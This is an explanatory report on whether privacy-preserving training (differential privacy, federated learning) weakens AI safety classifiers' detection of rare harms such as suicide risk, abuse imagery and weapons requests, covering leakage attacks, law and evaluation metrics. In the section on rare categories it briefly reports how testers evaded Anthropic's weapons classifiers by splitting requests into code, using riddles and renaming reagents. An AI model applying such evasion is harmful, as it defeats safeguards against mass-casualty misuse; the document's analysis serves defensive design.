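# Privacy-preserving training and the detection of rare but severe AI harms

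## Safety classifiers, rare harms and private training

Privacy-preserving training methods fit a machine-learning model to people's data while limiting what anyone can find out about a single person. Differential privacy sets a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the finished model. Federated learning leaves the data on people's devices, or with the organisations that hold it, and sends a central server only the changes that training makes to each local copy of the model.

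A safety classifier is a model that scores content or behaviour for a defined harm, so that a service can block, review or report it. A classifier needs examples to learn to recognise a suicidal message, and the most realistic examples are private messages that people in distress sent to a chatbot. This is the argument for training it privately. But the most severe harms often have the fewest examples. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one example, and federated learning hides the examples from the developers who would otherwise find and label them. Either method may therefore weaken detection where a miss does the most damage.

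### What a safety classifier does

A classifier gives a score to a message, an image or a whole exchange, and the company flags anything that scores above a threshold it has chosen. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once alongside conversations with its Claude models, each detecting one kind of policy violation, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The classifiers are also Claude models, either prompted or further trained for the task.

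The response to a flag depends on the harm. If a user seems to want spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the reply. In a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether, and for severe violations it can close the account. Anthropic also runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai, and its flags bring up a banner with helplines. OpenAI (2025) had been routing the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, but switched to GPT-5 Instant for a quicker reply where the user had not picked a reasoning model. When a biology request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

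The harm from a false alarm ranges from almost none (an unneeded banner) to substantial. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew the blocking would frustrate legitimate users. A revised classifier in August 2026 cut the diversions by about 85%.

Safety classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments) without slowing the service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade designed for this. A probe that uses very little compute reads the main model's internal activations, screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that uses more compute. In an earlier version, which used a small language model as the first stage, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second. Many false alarms are acceptable at the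 first stage because a flag only triggers a closer check, but a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the stronger classifier.

### How rare the severe harms are

The best published figures are for suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the 0.15% share for suicidal planning or intent from the previous October still held, it amounted to over 1.3 million people a week.

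These numbers are less certain than they look. OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. The company used its own detection system to find the conversations, and when only one message in 10,000 is a real case, even a tiny false alarm rate can produce as many false alarms as real cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the number of reports they make about child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but these counts are not base rates. Both companies report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes the reports to law enforcement. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports and Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 15,079. Neither company gives the number of uploads or conversations it checked alongside its figure. OpenAI also notes, in its child-safety report for the first half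 of 2025, that several reports can concern the same user or the same item.

Hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a database of known CSAM, produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports. A classifier for material not yet in any database produced 2,018, and another 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to a child. (These add up to 14,825, slightly less than the published total.) Hash matching involves no training on users' data, so private training cannot weaken it. Private training could weaken the classifier, which produced about 13% of the reports.

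No laboratory seems to have published a base rate for requests for help with mass-casualty weapons. The closest figure is a flag rate from Cunningham and colleagues, whose final system for guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Nearly all of those flags are probably false alarms, since Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same 0.05% as the rate of refusals on harmless queries. Still, the share of truly harmful traffic cannot exceed the flag rate divided by the classifier's recall (the share of harmful cases that it flags), so even if the classifier missed half of those cases, the base rate would be at most 0.1%.

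The true rate is likely far lower. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons over roughly a year. That is around one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, though the figure includes only the people OpenAI noticed. Anthropic's threat report for December 2025 to August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) lists biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious activity. According to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the report describes five such cases.

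Five cases are too few to train a classifier. Anthropic trains its weapons classifiers largely on synthetic text, which a model generates from written rules about what is and is not allowed. Privacy becomes a constraint when a developer also wants to train on what real users wrote.

### Differential privacy

A trained model can reveal its training data. Google PAIR's 2022 interactive explainer, *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?*, shows this with two toy models that separate red dots from blue ones. Their training sets differ only in the colour of one isolated dot, and the models' boundaries near that dot are plainly different. Anyone who can query the model can work out the dot's colour. The leak would be serious if the dot represented a person and its colour showed whether that person had ever told a chatbot about wanting to die.

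Differential privacy (DP) rules this out up to a stated limit. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, give the standard definition. Call two datasets D and D′ adjacent if they differ only in one person's data. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

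Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The set S can stand for anything someone might check about the finished model, such as "it gives this message a score above 0.9". The inequality must hold in both directions, whether the person's data is added or removed. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of privacy, fairness and interpretability, describes δ as the probability that the guarantee fails. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov set δ to one in a million.

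At ε = 1, one person's data can make any outcome at most e^ε ≈ 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a colleague's messages are in a training set of suicidal conversations, and can study the model indefinitely. Leaving δ aside, their estimate can rise to at most about 0.27% at ε = 1 and about 75% at ε = 8. If they start from even odds, the limits are 73% and 99.97%.

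The formal guarantee at ε = 8 therefore offers very little protection against a well-informed attacker. But it is a worst-case bound over all possible datasets and attacks, and a real attacker may fall far short of it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov aim for ε below 10 in most of their experiments, because smaller values hurt the model badly and larger ones may mean an unacceptable loss of privacy.

Ferry and colleagues note that the guarantee also covers anything done later to the output of a private procedure, as long as no one goes back to the data. A developer who picks a classifier's flagging threshold by looking at the same private conversations has gone back to the data, and must count that use against the privacy budget.

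### Training with DP-SGD

Ordinary training, known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeats one small step many times. It takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the error changes with each of the model's parameters) and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD is the standard private version:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters with probability q, so a batch holds about qN of them.
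2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖).
4. Add noise. Sum the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and divide by qN.
5. Update the parameters with this noisy average, scaled by the learning rate.
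6. Count the budget. An accounting method adds up the privacy cost of every step so far, and training stops before the total passes the chosen ε.

Without a limit on gradient length, a single odd example could change the model by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its influence. When clipping sets this limit, the strength of the privacy guarantee depends on the ratio of noise to the clipping limit (σ/C), the sampling probability and the number of steps. In one experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a small model to recognize handwritten digits from about 55,000 images. With a clipping limit of 1, noise of 0.8, batches of 256 and 60 passes through the data, the guarantee was ε = 6.23.

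Step 2 makes the method slow. For a larger image model, the same researchers needed 3.5 hours for one private pass through the data, while 30 ordinary passes took 8 hours. As written, the procedure also protects one example at a time. If a user contributed forty messages, a guarantee for each message protects the user much less, and protecting the user requires clipping all forty together.

### Federated averaging and secure aggregation

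In federated learning the participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Federated averaging is its basic algorithm:

1. The server picks a small group of clients and sends them the current model G.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, often for a few passes, and ends up with a local model L.
3. Each client sends back its update, the difference L − G.
4. The server adds up the updates and moves the shared model: new G = G + (η/n) × the sum of all (L − G). Here n is the total number of clients and η is a learning rate that the server sets.
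5. The server picks another group and repeats.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this to train a next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. They set η to 800, and since 800/80,000 is 1/100, each new shared model was the average of the 100 local ones.

The server in this scheme never receives a post, but it receives each client's update, which can reveal a great deal about the client's posts. In many language models, the parameters that represent a word at the input change only if the word occurred in the client's text, so the server could identify which words the client used.

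Secure aggregation closes that gap by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. Before sending anything, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the updates 2, 7 and 4. The first and second share the secret number 31, the first and third share 12, and the second and third share 50. The first client sends 2 + 31 + 12 = 45, the second sends 7 − 31 + 50 = 26, and the third sends 4 − 12 − 50 = −58. The server can't work out any client's update from these numbers, but they add up to 13, the same as 2, 7 and 4. Practical versions do this for every parameter, use arithmetic that wraps around so that each masked number looks uniformly random, and include a way to recover when a client drops out halfway.

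Even so, federated learning has no formal privacy guarantee of its own. The sum and the finished model still depend on every client's data, and anyone with access to the model can probe it as in the example of the red and blue dots. To see the problem in terms of the definition of DP, suppose training involves no randomness, and let S contain only the model produced when a certain client takes part. The probability of S is 1 with that client, but 0 without it if the model changes even slightly. No finite ε then satisfies the inequality unless δ is 1, which means no protection. Picking clients at random does not fix this, because nothing limits a client's influence in the rounds when the server picks it.

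A client that holds examples of a rare kind of harm faces the greatest privacy risk because its update is likely to push the model in an unusual direction, while a client whose data resemble everyone else's may be hard to spot in a sum of a hundred updates. Combining the two methods addresses this risk by clipping each client's whole update, adding noise to the sum, and tracking the privacy budget as in DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee then covers all of a client's data.

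### The question

Private training poses a special problem for rare harms if it lowers recall on them by more than it lowers overall performance, and by enough to matter. A fair test trains the same classifier on the same data with and without privacy, and sets both versions to the same rate of false alarms. A two-point drop in recall on every kind of harm would be a general effect of privacy, whereas a drop of one point overall and ten on suicide risk would indicate a special problem for rare harms.

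Such a loss may barely change overall accuracy. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or about 500 in a million. If a classifier's recall on those messages falls from 90% to 80%, it misses 50 more of them, but its accuracy over the million messages falls by only 0.005 percentage points.

There is good reason to suspect that private training reduces a safety classifier's accuracy more on rare harms than on common ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups than for the rest in photographs of faces, tweets, and images of plants and animals. However, none of their models was a safety classifier, and most had already learned general features from public data, which could help or hurt accuracy in ways that would not carry over to a different task.

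### Two meanings of rare

A rare category can be a small class of similar cases or a collection of cases that each look different. Google PAIR gives the example of a handwritten "1" that slants left. It is easy to recognise, but a standard training set contains only a few, so a private model tends to get them wrong. The same set has images labelled "3" of which one looks more like a 2 and another more like a 9. Even weak privacy protection makes the model misread these, and they share no pattern it could have learned.

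More data helps a model learn a small class whose examples resemble each other. Google PAIR tested this by turning some handwritten digits on their side to stand in for a minority. When 5% of the training digits were turned, only models with a lot of data and weak privacy classified them well. At 10% or 20%, models with stronger privacy did so with the same amount of data. More data helps much more slowly, if at all, when the rare cases are unlike each other, because ten more of them may have nothing in common with the eleventh. If only one training example could teach the model a particular case, differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from that example.

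A single category of severe AI harm often includes both cases that closely resemble one another and cases that don't. Many people who write to a chatbot about suicide probably use similar words, which a classifier can learn from a modest number of examples. Others never mention it directly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes subtle warning signs that look harmless individually and are spread across many messages or even separate conversations. Weapons requests vary more, because the people making them try to avoid any recognizable pattern. Attackers who tested Anthropic's classifiers split a request into pieces hidden in the functions of a computer program, wrote chemistry questions as riddles, and had the model call reagents "food flavorings". Under private training, a classifier could keep nearly all its recall on plainly worded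 requests and lose most of it on disguised ones, and a single recall figure for the category would average the two.

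## Deciding whose data to protect, and by what means

A developer who trains a classifier only on text that no private person wrote can skip private training and avoid any loss of recall it would cause. The data behind Anthropic's weapons classifiers nearly meets this condition because it is mostly synthetic. Paid testers who attack a model can also consent to the use of what they write. When a developer uses real people's messages or images, formal privacy is more justified the more exposure would hurt those people and the more easily outsiders can query the finished model.

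By that measure, a suicide classifier needs more protection than most. Finding someone's message among its positive training examples reveals that the person had probably thought about dying, while finding it in a spam filter's training set reveals almost nothing. Anyone with an account can also probe such a classifier, because a helpline banner shows users when it has flagged their message.

### Private training does not make a private service

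Differential privacy in training does not limit what data the classifier can process afterwards. A service could train at ε = 1, run the classifier over every message its users send, store the scores and pass the highest-scoring messages to reviewers without breaking the guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't cover labelling. Someone has to decide which messages are suicidal before training starts, which usually means reading them. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Constantin (2026) mentions The Next Web's September 2026 report that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations.

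Some services have the opposite problem, because they are private in use and may never yield an example to train on. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation hold the keys to it. Meta's private AI chat comes close to this by running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed zone in a server's processor. The zone can decrypt and process data but is designed to keep out the server's operating system and Meta's own administrators, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). In principle, a classifier could run inside the zone and show a helpline banner without anyone at the company seeing the message. But the company could not collect or even count the messages that the classifier missed. And if people in crisis prefer the private service, the examples available elsewhere come from a different group of people.

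Training privately on encrypted messages would not fully solve this. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* points out that the data could still reach other users who query the model, and that differential privacy is less secure than end-to-end encryption. Differential privacy only limits how much information leaks, while encryption is meant to reveal nothing to anyone without a key.

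### What a trained classifier can leak

Membership inference is an attack that tells whether a given example was in the training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. Confidence alone is a poor guide, though, since an easy example gets a confident score either way. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this in three steps:

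1. Train many models of the same kind, half of them with the target example and half without it.
2. Record how confident each model is about the example, and fit one bell curve to the models that trained on it and another to those that did not.
3. Query the real model and compare how likely its answer is under each curve.

On a standard set of small photographs, the attack was right only about 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But at a threshold strict enough that it wrongly flagged only one non-member in a thousand, it correctly identified 8.4% of the members. Average accuracy therefore understates the risk to people whom the attack identifies with near certainty, since its failure on everyone else does not protect them.

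Hiding the scores gives limited protection, because an attacker can learn from the model's decisions alone. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) altered an example little by little until the model's decision flipped. Training examples tend to need more alteration before this happens. A banner or a refusal would give an attacker the same kind of signal, although the service's operator could notice an account that sends hundreds of variants of one message.

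All these attacks need a copy of the message, and someone who has a copy of a colleague's suicidal message already knows that the colleague was suicidal. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only some other writing by the same person. It measures how much more probable each sample of that writing is under the fine-tuned model than under a reference model, and averages the results. On some datasets, it identified almost perfectly whose text the developer had used. But it needs the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which a classifier that returns only a score does not provide.

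Extraction, in which an attacker recovers the training text, also depends on what the model outputs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, some of which had appeared in only one document (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021). A classifier that outputs only a number can't reproduce text, but the risk is greater if the classifier is a fine-tuned language model and someone obtains its weights.

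Attacks on the original training data of large language models have been less successful. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, reached an AUC (the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member) below 0.7 in practical settings. This offers only limited reassurance about a safety classifier, because its fine-tuning set is far smaller, so each message has more weight, and the developer may train on it several times. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) also found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that attacks which fail on a single passage can succeed when the attacker pools evidence from many documents, on both original and fine-tuned models.

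### Unusual examples leak most

A model can learn to handle a typical message from the thousands like it, so adding one more makes hardly any difference. But it may handle an unusual message correctly only if that message was in the training set, and then its correct answer reveals that the message was there.

*Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same attack succeeds more often against some groups than others, with statistically significant gaps in realistic settings. It also shows that running existing attacks separately on each group can exaggerate the gap, which matters for anyone who audits a classifier with a few dozen examples of a harm. Differential privacy limits how large the gap can be, but in the paper's experiments it could reduce accuracy a lot.

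Deleting the most exposed examples can expose others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues removed the images that their attack identified most easily and trained again. Images that had been safe became exposed, because how exposed a person is depends on who else is in the data. If a developer drops the strangest accounts of abuse, the next strangest may become exposed, and the classifier loses its rarest training examples.

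None of these experiments attacked a classifier for suicide or abuse, so the size of the risk there is a guess. Someone who writes about suicide in common phrases is probably harder to expose than a victim who describes an unusual crime, because other people use the same phrases. Kandpal and colleagues likewise found that the most exposed users were people who contributed a large part of the data, people whose texts share a recognisable feature, and outliers. The examples a classifier most needs often come from the people whom exposure would harm most, and loosening the privacy guarantee to recover recall puts those same people at risk.

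### One user, forty messages

The privacy unit is whatever counts as one contribution under the guarantee. Suppose a developer trains at ε = 0.1 with the message as the unit, and one user contributed forty messages. In the worst case the bound for that user is the sum of forty small ones:

40 × 0.1 = 4, and e^4 ≈ 55

A heavy user's presence in the training data can make an outcome up to 55 times as likely, while a single message could make it only 1.1 times as likely. The other part of the privacy budget, δ, grows from one in a million to at most about one in 2,000. An attacker who starts with a 0.1% suspicion could end up at about 5%, compared with at most 0.11% for a user who sent one message. Accounting that follows the actual training algorithm can often prove a tighter bound, but heavy users still get less protection than light ones, and a person in a long crisis may well be a heavy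 user.

If the same forty messages came from five conversations and the conversation were the unit, the user's bound would be 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With the user as the unit, it would be 0.1 however much the person wrote, but the forty gradients would be clipped together. If they all pointed in the same direction at the maximum permitted length, each would contribute a fortieth of what it would have contributed alone. A developer can instead keep only four messages per user and train at ε = 0.025 per message, which gives the user the same bound of 0.1 but discards the other thirty-six messages.

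The protection that differential privacy gives depends on the privacy unit. Google trained its language model VaultGemma (2025) from scratch with differential privacy, and the guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A fact that recurs across many sequences may therefore lack the strong protection given to a fact that occurs in only one. Google chose a broader unit for its phone keyboard, Gboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes word-prediction models whose guarantee covers everything a device contributes. Neither system is a safety classifier, and it is unclear whether any AI laboratory trains its safety classifiers with differential privacy. Judging a laboratory's claim to do so requires knowing the privacy unit as well as ε and δ.

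Even the user can be the wrong unit to protect, because the person with the most to lose may not be a user. In abuse imagery, that person is the child in the picture, who has no account. If two hundred accounts uploaded images of the same child, a guarantee for each account would still allow the model to learn a good deal about the child from all the images together. Protecting the child requires grouping the images by victim, so somebody has to know which images show the same child. Similarly, when a user writes about a friend's suicide attempt, a guarantee for the user's account protects the friend equally only if no one else in the training set wrote about it.

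### What each means of protection covers

| Means | Whom it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in training | Anyone who studies the finished model, up to the budget | Staff and labellers who read the data; everything the classifier reads later |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | A developer who would otherwise see examples or single updates | Leaks from the finished model; who labels the examples |
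| Access controls (permissions, logs, deletion dates) | Curious staff and some thieves | Authorised readers; court orders; leaks from the finished model |
| Secure hardware | The operator of the server and its administrators | Flaws in the hardware or its software; leaks from the finished model |

Only differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal, but it may also reduce recall on rare harms the most. Access controls and secure hardware need not reduce recall, because they do not change what the model learns. For a classifier that never leaves the company's servers and only displays a banner, a developer might reasonably choose strict access controls and make little use of differential privacy. That choice is harder to justify for a classifier whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can query it without limit.

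Secure hardware has had the most attention lately. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it is appealing because a cloud server normally needs unencrypted data to train a model, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's version before launch and found several flaws that compromised its privacy model. Meta has since patched them all. Trail of Bits concludes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that any input the system fails to measure and any missing check can become a vulnerability.

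The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, has broader doubts. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, worry less about AI features that run entirely on a phone, but they question whether a TEE on a company's server can replace encryption, which mathematically guarantees that the company cannot read a message. The privacy technologist dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. The audit found the kind of flaw that the critics fear, but Meta fixed the flaws before anyone's messages depended on the system. For training, a TEE is still a clear improvement on an ordinary server that the developer's staff can read, though it is a weaker basis for promising users that no one could ever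 read their messages.

### What the law allows

The rules are strictest for child sexual abuse imagery. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, and wanting to build a detector is not in itself a defence. In the United States, a service that finds such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires the service to keep the reported material for a year and permits it to keep the material longer to reduce child sexual exploitation online. The Act does not specify whether training a classifier qualifies. Most developers therefore can't assemble such a training set, with or without differential privacy, and have to rely on the few organisations that hold the material lawfully.

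European law treats private messages as confidential, so a provider needs an exemption to scan them, even for child abuse. The previous exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, and its replacement runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The replacement, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), covers services such as webmail and messaging apps but excludes audio and anything with end-to-end encryption. A person's chat with an AI model is probably not a message between people under this law, in which case the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, applies to it directly.

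The exemption's storage rule limits the data available for training classifiers. After finding suspected abuse, a provider may store the data only to report it, suspend the user, make a hash of confirmed material, let the user seek redress, or answer requests from the authorities, and must delete it within twelve months. A company may therefore turn a newly discovered image into a hash that will catch exact copies, but the exemption does not allow it to use the image to teach a classifier what similar images look like. Confirmed cases of grooming are harder still to reuse because they have no hash.

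Under the exemption, technology that scans text may detect patterns that point to possible abuse, but it must not be able to deduce the substance of a conversation. A language model that reads the whole exchange seems unlikely to meet that condition. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown abuse image before the provider reports it. Providers must also publish their tools' false-positive rates every year, which could eventually supply some of the missing figures.

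Negotiations on permanent rules were still open in early December 2026. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (anoni.net community, 2026), at least nine member states want providers to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament would permit searches only for known images, against specific users and with prior approval, which Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, describes as a judge's permission. The negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted messages. Hashes are enough to find known images, but finding new images and grooming requires a classifier, so the argument over scope is largely about whether safety classifiers may run on private messages at all.

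Child-rights groups want the wider scope, including grooming, and Spain's representative told the other governments that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that they were still divided on important points six days earlier. Without a deal, the interim rules stay in force until 2028.

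Messages about suicide raise a different legal problem, because they are often health data. The GDPR generally forbids processing such data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a proposal that would let developers train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The proposal is not yet law, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Legitimate interest is not in itself one of the exceptions for health data, so the change might not cover the messages that a suicide classifier needs most. The member states would also keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The GDPR would therefore probably still apply to a developer who removes names but keeps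 the original messages.

The EU already has a narrower permission, covering the use of sensitive data to detect bias, in amendments to its AI Act that took effect in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. This may help a developer check whether a classifier misses more suicidal messages from one ethnic group than from another, but it is not a general licence to train on those messages.

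### The dispute over monitoring

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, objects to the monitoring itself. In an October 2026 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that AI companies score everything their users do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers, and that this is creating a larger and more efficient system of mass surveillance than any before it. He argues that people confide in chatbots because the exchange feels private, when it is closer to a huge group chat. Conversations with Tyler published the interview on 25 November as *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*. Marlinspike has a commercial interest in the issue because he runs Confer, a chat service whose conversations, he says, only the user can read.

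Constantin reports that Marlinspike proposes monitoring the models instead of the people. Laboratories would train narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general models. When Cowen asked whether AI watching AI really counts, Marlinspike said it does.

AI laboratories argue for monitoring use because even a well-behaved model can contribute to harm. Nearly everyone who asks how to grow bacteria may deserve an honest answer, but one person may plan to do harm with it. Someone can also spread a project over many conversations that each look harmless. Checks on the model's tendencies would miss both kinds of misuse. The companies can also cite results, such as the handful of possible bioweapons attempts that Anthropic says it disrupted and the many thousands of child-abuse reports a year. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes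 a middle course. Human reviewers see conversations in which a user seems to plan harm to others, and may alert the police to an imminent threat, but OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy.

Marlinspike's charge is much stronger against some designs than others. If a classifier scores a message, shows a helpline and discards the score, no other person learns anything, and the chatbot had to read the message anyway to reply. Storing the score creates a record that a thief or a court could obtain. Passing the conversation to a reviewer is surveillance in the ordinary sense, whatever its justification. When the harmful requests are as rare as those for weapons, most of the people whose conversations are read will have done nothing wrong. But developers also rely on reviewers' decisions for labelled examples from real use. A company that keeps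 every flag inside the conversation avoids most of what Marlinspike objects to, but it then has to train its classifier on synthetic text, volunteers' messages or data that never leave the user's device.

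## Measuring detection when the harm is rare

Whichever data a developer trains a classifier on, someone has to find out how many harmful conversations it misses. The usual measures do this badly when the harm is rare, and a developer who relied on them could conclude that private training doesn't make detection any worse.

Take a million conversations and a base rate (the share that are truly harmful) of 1 in 10,000. Then 100 conversations are harmful and 999,900 are not. A classifier with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% sorts them like this:

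| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%. The classifier correctly leaves 99% of harmless conversations unflagged, but there are almost 10,000 of those for every harmful one, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Staff who read every flagged conversation would read about 125 harmless ones for each harmful one they found.

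### Why accuracy and AUC barely move

Suppose private training lowers recall to 64% and doesn't change the false-positive rate. The classifier then misses 36 harmful conversations instead of 20. Its accuracy, the share of the million conversations it classifies correctly, falls from 98.9981% to 98.9965%, a drop of less than 0.002 percentage points. A program that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%.

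AUC doesn't depend on how rare the harm is, because it compares harmful conversations with harmless ones in pairs. However, it can barely change when recall falls sharply, because it gives equal weight to every part of the ranking and a service uses only the very top. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier catches a harmful conversation only if the conversation scores higher than 99% of the harmless ones. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 harmful conversations, and then 16 of those drop from outscoring 99.5% of harmless ones to outscoring 98%. Recall falls from 80% to 64%, but AUC falls by only 0.16 × 0.015 = 0.0024.

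AUC can also fall when the classifier catches just as many harmful conversations as before. Suppose five of 100 harmful conversations, all of which the classifier already missed, used to score higher than 90% of harmless ones and now score higher than only 50%. This lowers AUC by 0.02.

Some developers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and so is affected much more by false alarms. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, which accompanied a 2024 model, reports that this score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 when OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier version's training data. But precision depends on the base rate, so scores from different test sets are not comparable. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a test set that is half harmful and about 0.0001 at a base rate of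 1 in 10,000.

The clearest way to compare private and non-private models is by recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The developer picks a rate that the service can handle, sets each model's threshold separately so that it flags that share of harmless conversations, and counts how many harmful ones each model catches. The thresholds are fairly easy to set because harmless conversations are plentiful, but very low rates require a lot of data, because a rate of 0.05% yields only five false alarms among 10,000 harmless conversations.

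The false-positive rate should also be the one that the service will use. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, and two models have 80% and 64% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 0.05%, which is roughly the rate at which Anthropic runs its weapons classifiers, their recall would fall to about 45% and 27%. The weaker model would catch a fifth fewer harmful conversations than the stronger one at the 1% rate, but two-fifths fewer at 0.05%.

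### A moved threshold or a worse ranking

Private training could lower all of a model's scores without changing their order. If the developer keeps the old threshold, the model flags fewer conversations and recall falls, even though the model separates harmful conversations from harmless ones as well as before. Lowering the threshold restores recall. But if harmful conversations have dropped below harmless ones in the ranking, any threshold low enough to catch them will also flag the harmless ones that now score higher.

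With the same bell curves as before, the two faults give these results in a million conversations:

| Model and threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 80 | 20 | 9,999 |
| Same ranking, threshold now too strict | 64 | 36 | about 2,500 |
| Same ranking, threshold reset | 80 | 20 | 9,999 |
| Worse ranking, same false-positive rate | 64 | 36 | 9,999 |
| Worse ranking, threshold lowered to regain recall | 80 | 20 | about 33,000 |

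Recall is 64% with either fault, so the developer also has to check the false alarms to tell which fault is present. If they fell along with recall, the threshold probably caused at least part of the drop. When an experiment applies one fixed threshold, such as 0.5, to both the ordinary and the private model, its results mix the two faults. Some of the loss attributed to privacy may then be something a developer could have reversed in minutes by changing the threshold.

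Resetting one overall threshold works less well if scores fell for only one kind of harm, such as disguised weapons requests. A threshold low enough to catch those requests would bring in false alarms for every kind of harm. The developer would do better to give disguised weapons requests their own score and threshold.

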